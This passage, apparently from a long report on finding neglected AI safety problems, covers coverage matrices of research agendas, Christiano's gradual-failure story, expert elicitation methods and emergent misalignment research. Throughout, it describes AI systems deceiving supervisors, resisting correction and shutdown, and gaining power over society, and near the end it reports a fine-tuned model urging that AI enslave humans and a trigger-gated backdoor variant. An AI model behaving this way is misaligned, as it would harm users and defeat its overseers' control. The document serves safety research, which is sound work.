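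The matrix omits some agendas, including some of the largest bodies of work in the field, because Arb Research links them to none of the 13 problems. One is "control", the search for ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert safety measures, which has 22 listed outputs. Lie and deception detectors, with 11 outputs, are also left out, although a working lie detector would plainly help supervisors whom an AI system is trying to fool. So is iterative alignment, which occupies more people than any other agenda for which the reviewers give an estimate.

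The counts also depend on how broad each row is. Goal misgeneralisation covers almost any case in which a system behaves well in training and badly afterwards, so many agendas could help with it, whereas the row about bargaining among superintelligences covers one specific situation. Davidad also didn't write the list as a set of events. "Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe" is a warning, and the last entry, in its original form, is an ethical obligation. Coders may find it hard to say what it would mean for research to block either one.

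### What the zero means

The row for plans too complex to understand has a count of zero, which looks like the kind of gap a coverage matrix should find. The zero could also result from the review's scope, a coding error, or a decision to put the relevant work in another row.

Arb Research's review excludes policy and strategy, which explains some of the rows with few agendas well, because several of davidad's answers lie in those areas. For example, only three agendas address the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. They are defences against poisoned training data, safeguards for models that anyone can download, and a search for overlooked technical ideas. None of them is about davidad's answer, a worldwide limit on computing power, which work on policy would cover. The review's scope is a poor explanation for the zero agendas on complex plans, though,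 because davidad's answer to that problem is technical and within that scope.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes an agenda built on that answer, *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, which covers work on AI systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal specification. The entry names davidad's programme under both its current and former titles, estimates that 10 to 100 people work in the area, and lists four outputs for the year, including a benchmark for AI agents that make plans. Since the row has a count of zero, the reviewers did not link this agenda to complex plans, even though davidad offers the same approach as the solution to them.

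Another relevant agenda, "extracting latent knowledge", is listed under the problem of fooling human supervisors. It aims to read what a model knows from its internal activity. Arb Research gives two uses for it: catching a model that deceives its evaluators, and supervising tasks that are too difficult for people to verify directly. The second use nearly repeats the review's description of the problem in the empty row, that plans "may be too complex for humans to verify directly". But the reviewers coded the agenda only under fooling supervisors. They also left the row empty despite listing work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can assess a question it could not settle alone.

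The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes its codes as a "best guess" in its methodology. The reviewers divided the agendas among the team and report no figure for agreement between coders. They asked which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded, and reasonable people could answer that differently. The phrase "pivotal process" may also have discouraged the reviewers from choosing some problems. Three of the 13 problems are about pivotal processes, and together they have only 5 of the 128 assignments. Few researchers describe their work as a contribution to a single course of action that will prevent catastrophe, so a coder relying on their descriptions would seldom choose these problems.

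The zero therefore comes mostly from the coding. Recoding would probably give the row several agendas, but that wouldn't show that any of them can solve the problem. A commenter on davidad's list doubted that formal checking could handle a model of the world large enough to be useful. Davidad replied that he did not expect existing checking methods to scale well, and called building a suitable framework for modelling the world "the hard part".

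A narrower gap may remain. Much of the work on fooled supervisors deals with an AI system that knows something and hides it. But an honest system could also have a plan that is too complicated for anyone to follow and that causes harm neither people nor the system foresaw. A lie detector would not catch this, and neither would reading the system's internal knowledge, because the system doesn't know about the danger. If the row described this event, coders would have something more definite to look for and could count the work on it separately from the work on deception.

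### Taking a failure story apart

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* (2019) as an alternative to the familiar picture of a hostile AI suddenly seizing power. Its first part, "You get what you measure", describes a slow catastrophe. Some goals, such as persuading someone, are easy to measure over a short time, but others, such as helping someone work out what is true, are hard to measure. Machine learning is very good at easily measured goals because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever raises the score. Human institutions already pursue these goals more effectively than hard-to-measure ones, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen that gap.

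A police force might first use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually the easiest way to do this is to hide the force's failures, suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies that maximise profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people recognise such problems and improve the measures. But as the system becomes more complex, that work also becomes too hard for them, and they hand it to AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. People do get richer during this period, and educated observers honestly disagree about whether things are going well. By the end, humans have lost any real ability to influence where their society is heading.

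The table splits the story into eight steps and adds one assumption that Christiano leaves mostly implicit. The coding is only an illustration. Only one coder worked on it, and it takes the 13 problems as they appear in davidad's list.

| Step or assumption | Nearest of the 13 problems (agendas) | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves faster at goals that are easy to measure than at goals that are hard to measure | Values are hard to specify (24) | Partial |
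| Companies, police forces and legislatures come to depend on AI that pursues such measures | None | None |
| The measures stop tracking what people wanted | Values are hard to specify (24) | Close |
| Correcting the measures becomes too complex for people, who hand that over as well | Plans too complex to understand (0) | Partial |
| Society loses the ability to notice that it has gone off course | None | None |
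| Many AI systems pursuing simple goals together defeat attempts at correction | AI resists correction and shutdown (6) | Partial |
| Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily | Someone else deploys first (3) | Partial |
| People lose real influence over the direction of society | None | None |
| AI tools do not improve human judgement enough to stop the drift (assumption) | None | None |

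Four of the nine rows have no counterpart, though a second coder might link the loss of influence to the problem about bargaining among superintelligences, which would leave three. The partial matches are also weaker than they look. For example, the problem of AI resisting correction concerns a single agent with a reason to avoid shutdown, while in Christiano's story reformers face millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, whose combined effect is to block reform. Giving every system a reliable off switch might not help if society depends on what the systems do.

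#### Losing the ability to notice

This step doesn't quite fit the closest existing row, on fooling human supervisors, which has 26 agendas. That row concerns a supervisor who examines an AI system and comes away with a false impression. In Christiano's story, the people who would have to notice the problem are voters, journalists and officials, who learn about the world through institutions that have themselves been optimising for appearances. One of the measures is "appear to be prosperous". Every system could be doing what its operator asked, without deceiving that operator, while the public's understanding of the world gets steadily worse. Christiano warns that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

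Detecting this event would require studying people and institutions as well as models. A team could track the gap between reported crime and crime found in independent victim surveys, and check whether it widens where police rely more on AI. Or it could plant faults in a simulated public service and test whether officials with AI advisers find them as often as officials without. These examples are invented, but they show that the row is specific enough to design a study around.

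Arb Research's review does include work on nearby steps. A paper by Marcus Williams and colleagues, on manipulation and deception by language models optimised for user feedback, is directly relevant to measures that stop tracking what people want. It is listed under iterative alignment, so it counts towards none of the 13 problems. Batu El and James Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, on misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences, is listed under emergent misalignment. Both papers are about how models behave towards an audience, and judging by their subjects, neither appears to address whether a whole society can still tell that something is wrong.

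Relevant studies could lie outside the review's scope, so the missing row doesn't prove neglect. Writers on AI risk have since named a similar process "gradual disempowerment". But a reader in 2019 could have identified this row from the story alone, without any term to search for, six years before Arb Research matched its agendas to davidad's problems.

#### What the objections add

Critics of a failure story often point to an unstated assumption, which can become another row. *Threat Model Literature Review* raises three doubts about the first part of Christiano's story. The resulting society may not be much worse than a familiar one run by shareholders and corrupt officials. Without AI systems that actively seek power, people may be able to keep producing acceptable measures, because the difficulty grows gradually. And AI may improve human reasoning enough to solve the problem without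 any special effort.

Carl Shulman made a related argument in the comments on Christiano's post, that the halfway state Christiano describes would not last. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he expects them to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like manipulative social media feeds. If they have lost the power to do so, he expects the situation to get much worse quickly. Christiano had conceded that the period might look brief to an onlooker.

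The last row in the table comes from these objections. Christiano's story assumes that AI tools will improve human judgement too little and too late. If Shulman is right, that assumption is false and the story fails. If he is wrong, research that made the assumption false would still block the story, even if nobody found a better way to measure crime or welfare. None of the 13 problems is about whether AI could strengthen people's ability to oversee society, perhaps because davidad's list covers what AI might do wrong.

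The coding also depends on which version of the story the coder uses. *Threat Model Literature Review* notes that the first part of the story is ambiguous about whether the AI systems seek power, and that Christiano's later comments suggest they do. The DeepMind team analysed a version without power-seeking because it differed most from other threat models, and the table follows that choice. Including power-seeking would add a tenth row, which would match a problem that already has 8 agendas.

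### Whose stories become rows

A researcher could use many stories instead of one, but the stories may be less varied than their number suggests. Of the ten threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review*, eight end with misaligned AI systems seeking power. The other two are Christiano's first part and a story by Andrew Critch in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Competition drives Critch's story, so it hardly matters which company automates first. A matrix built from all ten would have many rows about power-seeking and only a few about failures in which no AI is especially malicious.

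The ten threat models also share technical assumptions. Seven of them involve goal misgeneralisation, which is the largest row in the Shallow Review's matrix. This overlap may mean that researchers are rightly working on the danger most threat models share, or that the same people write the stories and choose the research. Christiano wrote two of the ten, and Arb Research names him among the people associated with extracting latent knowledge. Shah wrote another, and its first public write-up was in the review itself. If a small community tends to overlook a problem, its stories and research agendas will probably both omit it, and comparing them will not reveal it.

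Choosing a list written alongside its solutions carries a similar risk. A single programme supplies the answers to all 13 of davidad's problems, and a problem it could not address would have fit poorly on the list. Wei Dai, who drew the earlier distinction between legible and illegible problems, tested the list with a scenario in which AI-powered "memetic warfare" makes everyone effectively insane. He asked how anyone could check whether an AI's argument was leading people astray without first settling what human values are. davidad replied that the programme would avoid the accidental version of this scenario because it accepts only descriptive arguments that a plan meets its specification. He said the deliberate version belonged under the listed problem of someone else deploying an unsafe superintelligence.

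Dai had already raised the same scenario under Christiano's post. Christiano put it among problems unrelated to intent alignment, his term for getting AI to try to do what people want, while Dai thought it was an extreme case of getting what you can measure, the subject of the first part of Christiano's post. So three well-informed people classified one scenario in three ways. If each of them coded a matrix, they might all mark the scenario as covered, but on the basis of different research.

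Proposed solutions can also supply rows that the original stories lack. To make pivotal processes fair, davidad suggests a bargain among all stakeholders. If they could not agree, a randomly chosen person would decide. A commenter objected that a few fanatics who wanted AI to torture heretics could dominate the outcome, because everyone else would have to make large concessions to avoid even a small chance that a fanatic would be chosen. Whether or not the objection is right, coders can look for cases where a fair procedure gives a cruel minority control over the result, which is not among the 13 problems.

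Vivid stories can also bias the comparison. In the same discussion of *What failure looks like*, Dai worried that a reader could fixate on one vivid story and treat it as the main or only danger. He listed five scenarios that Christiano's post left out or did not make prominent, including one in which groups of people settle space and use AI to build their own versions of utopia, some of them terrible. A dramatic story has many distinct moments that can each become a row, while a slow or dull process may get one row or none. The number of rows a problem gets therefore depends more on how someone told the story than on how dangerous the problem is.

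Readers can disagree about what happens in a story. Shulman complained that a Vox article on Christiano's post had left out the military takeover that the post implied, and he blamed the post's wording. Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the end state clear. Two people should therefore split each story into rows separately and compare their lists before anyone starts coding. When several stories contain the same event, the coders can merge the rows and note where each came from, but they should not count stories that copy one another's assumptions as independent warnings.

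Some problems will not appear in any story. A writer describing a catastrophe is unlikely to include people slowly losing their sense of when they owe an apology, because nothing much seems to happen. The matrix would then have no row for that problem, however carefully two coders filled it in.

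## Asking experts for problems that are not on the list

A family mediator might be the first to notice that clients who let an AI assistant write their apologies no longer recognise when they owe one. But few surveys about AI would invite a mediator, and many would leave no space for such an answer. Whether elicitation (a structured procedure for getting judgements or ideas from experts) picks up such a problem depends on who takes part, what they see first and what happens to an idea that only one person has.

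### What a fixed list leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues described how they built their survey of research priorities in enough detail to show where ideas can get left out. They took much of their list from existing reviews, especially a 2024 overview by Anwar and colleagues of safety challenges in language models. About 15 experts then suggested additions, removals and changes, and the team settled on 20 categories, balancing wide coverage against a manageable length. They included only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, which excluded governance and social factors.

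The team invited first authors and some co-authors of the papers it cited as examples of each sub-area. It found others through further literature searches and experts' recommendations. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part. They chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the sub-areas they knew.

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, an average of about five per sub-area, but these were spread unevenly. Sixteen people rated the sub-area on hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, while 29 sub-areas went unranked because they got fewer than three ratings for importance or for tractability. Some minimum makes sense, but the top-ranked sub-area, on forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance and would have gone unranked with one fewer.

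We would also expect a neglected area to get too few ratings, since few people would know enough to rate it. Someone looking for neglected areas might therefore learn more from the 29 excluded sub-areas, which the team lists in an appendix, than from the 15 it ranks as most promising. Some of the 29 may have received few ratings for other reasons, such as a specialist being too busy to reply.

Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list. The team gives this number in a footnote and concludes that its list did not fully cover the technical work under way. Nobody rated the 16, and the team does not say what they are, so a funder who reads the ranking can't find out. They may already have names, since the team describes the gap in terms of active research, and some may be finer divisions of listed topics.

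The team was right to ask what was missing, since the survey would not otherwise have found the 16. It also asked which indicators would best measure progress in each sub-area, which is a direct way to look for missing metrics. But it asked respondents about sub-areas missing from a category only after they had rated that category, so a problem that fitted none of the 20 categories had no obvious place in the survey.

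#### Why recruiting from the list favours the list

The team sent about five invitations for every sub-area on the list. An unlisted problem gets an advocate only if someone invited for another reason happens to know about it. Suppose 20 people understand such a problem, and each has a one in ten chance of being invited and then a one in ten chance of replying. The chance that none of them joins the panel is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. These odds are invented, but the response rate is close to the survey's own.

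When some categories drew few responses, the team invited 45 more experts in those categories. This was sensible, but it could only add responses for categories already on the list.

Recruitment can also affect the ratings. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one research direction 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about the field, but people invited because they had published on a topic would probably think well of it anyway. The responses were anonymous, so the team could not check whether experts favoured their own areas. The team suggests that future surveys ask for respondents' areas of expertise and use them in the analysis.

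The panelists also had fairly similar backgrounds. Of the 43 who answered the questions about themselves, 84% gave their main expertise as machine learning, AI, computer science or engineering, and 7% gave public policy or governance. That suits a survey of technical research, but the panel probably included few people who see what happens to users over several years.

Even the name of the field can narrow the answers. The May 2025 report calls its subject "AI reliability and security", but the abstract that O'Brien and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML calls it "AI safety and security". A respondent asked what is missing from "reliability" might not think of a slow harm to users, but might mention it if asked about "safety".

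### The car that would not start

A list can also change how much its readers think is missing. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which is about the diagrams engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. Its full diagram for a car that fails to start had six main branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief (such as vandalism), plus a seventh for "all other problems".

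Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later described the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). Some college students saw the full diagram, and others saw one of two shortened versions, each missing three main branches. The students imagined 100 delayed trips and estimated how many each branch would cause. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

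If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have raised the share they gave to "other" by the total share that people who saw the full diagram gave to those branches. The experimenters also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches missing | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" with full adjustment | "Other" as estimated | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
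|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Those who saw the full diagram blamed the battery for 26% of delays, but those in the first row blamed it for 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of risks may therefore hide some causes of danger and make the total danger seem smaller.

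Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. In the table, however, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same branches missing moved 16%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the shortened one, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Using experts should therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

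#### What causes the effect

The original explanation was availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. A student who doesn't see "ignition" on the page may not think of it. But people may also have trouble deciding where a cause belongs, or may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted those causes. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguous categories could add to it. Ambiguity matters in research surveys too. Someone worried about the loss of human skills might see "evaluation methodology and metrics" on a list of research areas, decide that it covers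 the worry and leave the box for missing topics empty.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that the earlier explanations could not fully account for the bias and proposed another cause. They argued that people start by giving every category on the page equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The estimates therefore change when the same possibilities are divided into different categories, an effect known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found that the bias weakened as people knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

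However, partition dependence cannot explain all of the car results. An equal split across a shortened diagram with four categories would give "other" 25%, and full adjustment would have given it much more. A pull towards 25% should have left the estimates between those two values. All three groups in the table gave "other" less than 25%, so something else, perhaps availability, must have lowered their estimates.

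In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman submitted their plan for review, then repeated several 2003 experiments on partition dependence with 603 Americans. In an example from that research, people asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may start from a probability of one half, while people asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday may start from one seventh. Ding and Feldman mostly confirmed such effects on judgements, though they were weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for an effect on people's choices between two options. A funder's decisions may therefore be less sensitive than survey ratings to how a list divides the field.

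None of these experiments tested whether seeing a list makes experts name fewer missing research problems, and dividing up 100 delays is a different task from writing down what nobody has studied. The experiments still give reason to worry about a survey that names 105 sub-areas and asks at the end of each category what else there might be. Warning experts that the list is incomplete may not help much, since the students were warned too.

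### Asking before showing the list

The simplest precaution is to ask an open question first, so that the list cannot shape the first answers. Respondents write down the problems they know about and submit their answers before they see the list. They can add more afterwards, but the surveyor keeps the additions separate to show which problems came up without the list.

An open question is also biased, because people tend to write down whatever they have heard about recently. Slovic and colleagues compared the coverage of 41 causes of death in two American newspapers with ordinary people's estimates of how often each occurred. The papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about death from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in the papers. Newspapers may have shaped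 people's beliefs, or editors may have printed what people already cared about, but either way, people answering an open question would have named homicide often and diabetes rarely.

An AI expert asked to list problems on a blank page may write "deception" or "bioweapons" because colleagues discuss them every week. It may help to ask about experience instead of worries. One possible question is "What have you seen go wrong, or change slowly, that you had trouble describing to a colleague?", which is aimed directly at things that have no convenient name.

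### Nominal groups and Delphi rounds

In a nominal group, people meet and each silently writes down ideas. A facilitator then goes round the room, recording one idea from each person at a time until nobody has any left. The group discusses the list to clarify the ideas, and then each member privately votes on them or ranks them.

Silent writing is the most useful part of the process for finding unlisted problems. In brainstorming experiments, people who work alone and then pool their ideas have repeatedly produced more distinct ideas than the same number of people talking together. One reason is that only one person can speak at a time in a discussion, and the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait. Going round the room also gives a junior member as many turns as a famous one.

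Problems raised during the silent writing can then be lost in the vote. Suppose one of 20 members knows about a problem and rates its importance 5 out of 5, while the other 19 have never heard of it and cautiously give it a 2. Its average is 2.15, well below a familiar problem that everybody rates 4. If the facilitator let people answer "don't know" and the other 19 did so, the average would be 5, but it would be based on one rating. A survey that requires three ratings, like that of O'Brien and colleagues, would still leave the problem out.

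In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately rather than in a meeting. A facilitator collects their answers and sends back an anonymous summary, often with the reasons people gave. The experts can then change their answers, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Since the experts don't know who holds which view, they can disagree with a prominent colleague or change their minds without embarrassment.

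Many of the experiments on Delphi used questions with known answers or forecasts that researchers could soon check. Delphi generally did better than ordinary discussion in these experiments, but they provide little evidence of how well it finds problems that nobody has listed. The first round matters most for finding such problems. In the classic version, the facilitator starts with an open question, but in many later studies the facilitator starts with a list from the literature. Participants can then refine their ratings of known topics over several rounds without having much reason to name a new one.

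The later rounds can also remove unusual ideas. An expert who sees that the group's median rating for a topic is 2 may lower their own rating from 5 to 4 without learning anything new. Organisers often keep only items supported by an agreed share of the panel, such as 70% or 80%. This is reasonable for medical guidelines, where agreement is the aim, but organisers searching for unlisted problems need to keep ideas that only one person can explain.

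### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning looks for issues that are not yet widely known but could become important. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, has led a yearly scan of threats and opportunities for nature since 2009. His group combines a Delphi-like procedure with a wide search for suggestions.

Members first ask their own colleagues for ideas, and each member submits a few issues with short descriptions. Everyone then privately scores the issues for novelty and possible impact, and records whether they had heard of each one. For each of the highest-scoring issues, members who did not propose it look into the evidence, and the group meets to discuss the findings. Members then score the issues a final time, and the group publishes the 15 that remain.

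This procedure handles unfamiliar ideas better than an ordinary vote because members give little-known issues higher scores. It also separates proposing an issue from investigating it. Members have to read about a problem they have never heard of before the final scoring, whereas members of a nominal group may hear only a minute's explanation.

The first scan included microplastic pollution, which later became a large field of research and a concern for governments. One success is encouraging but doesn't show that the method works. An evaluation would also have to count the published issues that turned out to be minor and the important issues that the group scored too low to publish. The discarded issues matter most because they would show how often the scoring removed something valuable.

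The typical failure comes in the first round of scoring, because an issue needs a title and a convincing paragraph before anyone investigates it, and an outsider's vague worry often has neither. Members may also assume that an issue they have not heard of is unlikely to matter, even when instructed to reward novelty. The organisers of a scan of AI risks could investigate a random sample of the low-scoring issues as well as the top ones. If the sample contained as many good candidates as the top group, they would know that the first scores had not identified the better candidates.

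### Premortems

In a premortem, a project team looks for weaknesses in a plan by assuming that it has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has ended in disaster. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the leader goes round the room collecting one reason at a time. The team then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein (2007) explains in *Performing a Project Premortem* that people are often reluctant to voice doubts during planning, and that the exercise makes it safer to do so.

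Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked one group to explain an outcome as if it had certainly happened, and another to explain it as something that might happen. Imagining the outcome as certain, which is called prospective hindsight, increased the number of reasons people gave by about 30%.

Klein reports this as a 30% increase in people's ability to *correctly* identify reasons for future outcomes. *The premortem*, a chapter on the evidence for the method, points out that the experiment does not support this claim, because Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. The extra 30% could include valuable warnings, weak guesses or the same idea in different words. More reasons are still useful for finding unlisted problems if somebody checks them later. The chapter also describes the academic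 literature on premortems as thin.

Evidence from real projects is also more about the number of problems found than their quality. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members, early in a year-long project to make a game. The teams found an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Most of the reasons were about carrying out the design, communication within the team and games that were too complex, but few teams simplified their designs. A premortem can thus produce a long list of fairly familiar problems that people then do little about.

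EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The reviewers concluded that the method had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks, but they already regarded premortems as a best practice.

Premortems may also change what people blame for failure. Gandhi (2021) compared them with imagining a good outcome, imagining an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, and doing no exercise. The three preregistered studies and a pilot had 2,345 participants in total. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but they made people more inclined to blame a bad result on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. Staff at an AI company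 who imagine a disaster might therefore blame a reckless competitor. Asking them to include at least one cause within their own company could correct for this.

A standard premortem also needs a plan that can fail, and AI safety has no single plan. An organiser could instead describe a future in which the known problems have been solved, for example: "It is 2036. Developers solved every problem on the standard lists of AI risks, and their models passed every safety test. People are nevertheless much worse off because of AI. What happened?" Respondents can't answer this by repeating those lists. They may still choose a sudden disaster because it makes a better story, so a second version should say that the harm developed slowly and that nobody can agree when it began.

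### A protocol that keeps single mentions

A panel on AI risk could combine these methods. The protocol below is untested as a whole, and its numbers are only a guide. It assumes 40 participants and about 80 distinct suggestions.

1. **Recruit half the panel without using the list.** Choose 20 people from the usual research literature and 20 from fields that see the effects of AI at first hand, such as teaching, medicine, mediation, customer support and accident investigation. Ask each person to recommend someone who sees failures that they do not.
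2. **Ask for experience.** Before showing any list of AI risks, ask participants what they have seen go wrong or change slowly. Give them several blank lines and have them work alone. They should describe an event, as in a coverage matrix, and need not give it a name.
3. **Run both versions of the premortem.** Use the future in which every listed problem is solved, first with no further detail and then with a slow harm. Participants again write alone.
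4. **Offer a few general prompts.** Save these until participants have run out of ideas, since prompts are also a kind of list.
5. **Show the list.** Ask what is missing, both within the existing categories and outside all of them. Record these answers separately from the earlier ones.
6. **Merge with care.** Two people decide independently which suggestions describe the same event with the same cause. They keep the original wording, and the people who made the suggestions can veto a merger.
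7. **Have outsiders investigate.** Two participants from other fields spend about 20 minutes on each suggestion. They record whether they had heard of it and what evidence would change their minds.
8. **Use votes only to set the order of work.** Publish every suggestion, including those that came from one person and those that got no votes.

The prompts in step 4 could come from Slovic and colleagues, who collected ways experts have overlooked routes to disaster. Experts have been slow to detect harm that builds up over time, such as the effects of acid rain. They have also failed to foresee how people will respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees, for example, can encourage building on flood plains and so increase the average yearly loss. Experts also miss cases where one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single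 fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their control cables apart.

The organiser should keep a register of suggestions. These three entries are invented:

| Suggestion in the participant's words | Field of those who made it | When it came up | People | Investigators who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clients can't tell any more when they owe someone an apology" | Family mediation | Before the list | 1 | 0 of 2 |
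| "Junior staff approve the AI's repairs because they never learned to make them" | Software (3), medicine (1) | Before the list | 4 | 2 of 2 |
| "Two AI checkers missed the same error because both came from one model" | Accident investigation | After the prompts | 1 | 1 of 2 |

Requiring at least two people to mention a problem would delete the first and third entries. Someone might also shorten the register by filing the first two under "deskilling". The mediator's observation would still be counted, but readers wouldn't know it was about apologies. A single mention doesn't prove that a problem exists, and that has to be checked separately. The number of single mentions also helps estimate how many problems the panel missed.

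Recording each participant's field helps the organiser interpret the answers. Four mentions of a problem from one research group may reflect a single conversation, whereas two from a teacher and a doctor who have never met are more likely to be independent. The field also shows whether people mainly suggest problems that their own work would solve. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this in their survey because it was anonymous. In a small panel, "family mediation" could identify the only mediator, so the organiser can publish a broader label, such as "social professions", and store the exact field separately.

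The extra work is manageable. Assigning two investigators to each of 80 suggestions creates 160 short investigations, or four per participant. At 20 minutes each, these add 80 minutes of reading per person to the time spent on writing and premortems. Busy experts may refuse, and paying them would probably help. O'Brien and colleagues are considering an honorarium for future surveys.

The organiser could also use the panel to test whether seeing the list narrows people's thinking, as the fault-tree experiments suggest. A random half of the participants would see the list before the open question, and the other half would see it afterwards. The organiser would then compare how many suggestions in each group fell outside the list. If the list does narrow people's thinking, the half that sees it first will contribute fewer new problems. But the test would measure the effect among people who work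 on AI, instead of inferring it from experiments in which students considered why a car would not start.

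## Reading anomalies in existing work

Expert panels can only name problems their members have already noticed, but published work sometimes contains signs of a problem that nobody has recognised. An anomaly is a reproducible observation that the field's current concepts did not predict and do not describe well. Researchers often mention such an observation in a sentence or an appendix and don't pursue it. Someone who collects these observations can look for the problem behind them even if it has no name.

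### From odd results to a candidate problem

The reader goes through papers, appendices and system cards (developers' descriptions of a new model and their tests of it) and copies out every result that the writers report but do not explain. Keyword searches are more useful here than in a survey, because writers on any subject use the same few phrases for surprise, such as "unexpectedly" or "we leave an explanation to future work". But writers also call results surprising to advertise them, and may describe a strange result in a flat tone, so searches cannot replace reading. For each observation, the reader notes the model, the prompts, how often the behaviour occurred and what the researchers compared it with.

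Most anomalies have ordinary causes, so the next step is to rule out error and chance by taking fresh samples, reading the raw outputs and scoring them a second way. Many studies use a language model as the judge, and when the behaviour is rare, even a judge with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 50 of 10,000 answers, and the judge flags all 50 but also flags 1% of the normal answers. It will flag about 150 answers, and about 100 of those will be mistakes.

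The reader then groups the observations that recur, preferably by cause. If one model insults users because of its training data and another does so because the conversation has gone on too long, the two cases belong in different groups. For each group, the reader asks what problem would have made these results expected. A good answer also predicts something nobody has checked yet, since it is easy to invent an explanation that fits known results.

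Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) helps explain why researchers often don't follow up on such results. Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework. When a result does not fit, they usually suspect a mistake or put it aside, and they question the framework only after many of these results have accumulated. This is often sensible, because many discrepancies are mistakes. AI safety has no single framework of the kind Kuhn described, but its benchmarks and topic lists have a similar effect, because a researcher with a deadline has little reason to pursue a result that no benchmark covers.

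### How researchers came upon emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, began with an odd answer in a study of something else. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were testing whether language models can describe their learned behaviour. The team had fine-tuned models to prefer gambles, for example choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then called themselves "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training data contained no such words.

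The team next fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for ratings out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

*On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a comment in which Betley explains why the team followed up on that second number. Models had so far described their learned behaviour fairly accurately, so the team decided to check whether this one really was misaligned.

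The model refused to give a recipe for napalm in the first check, which was reassuring. The researchers then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. The model's answers included a suggestion to take expired medication, a wish to kill people who were dangerous to it, and a claim that AI should enslave humans. A safety test that only checked whether the model refused dangerous requests might have missed these answers.

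The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. At 5.9%, someone who read ten answers would have a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.941¹⁰), assuming the answers were independent. With 50 answers, that chance falls to about 5%.

The team then changed one factor at a time to find out what caused the effect. The table combines the accounts in Quanta Magazine and *On Emergent Misalignment*.

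| What the team fine-tuned on | Possible cause it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | The flawed code alone | No misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | Weaker refusals | Far fewer malicious answers to harmless questions than after insecure code |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Whether the effect can stay hidden | Misalignment only with the trigger |
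| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Something specific to code | Some misalignment |

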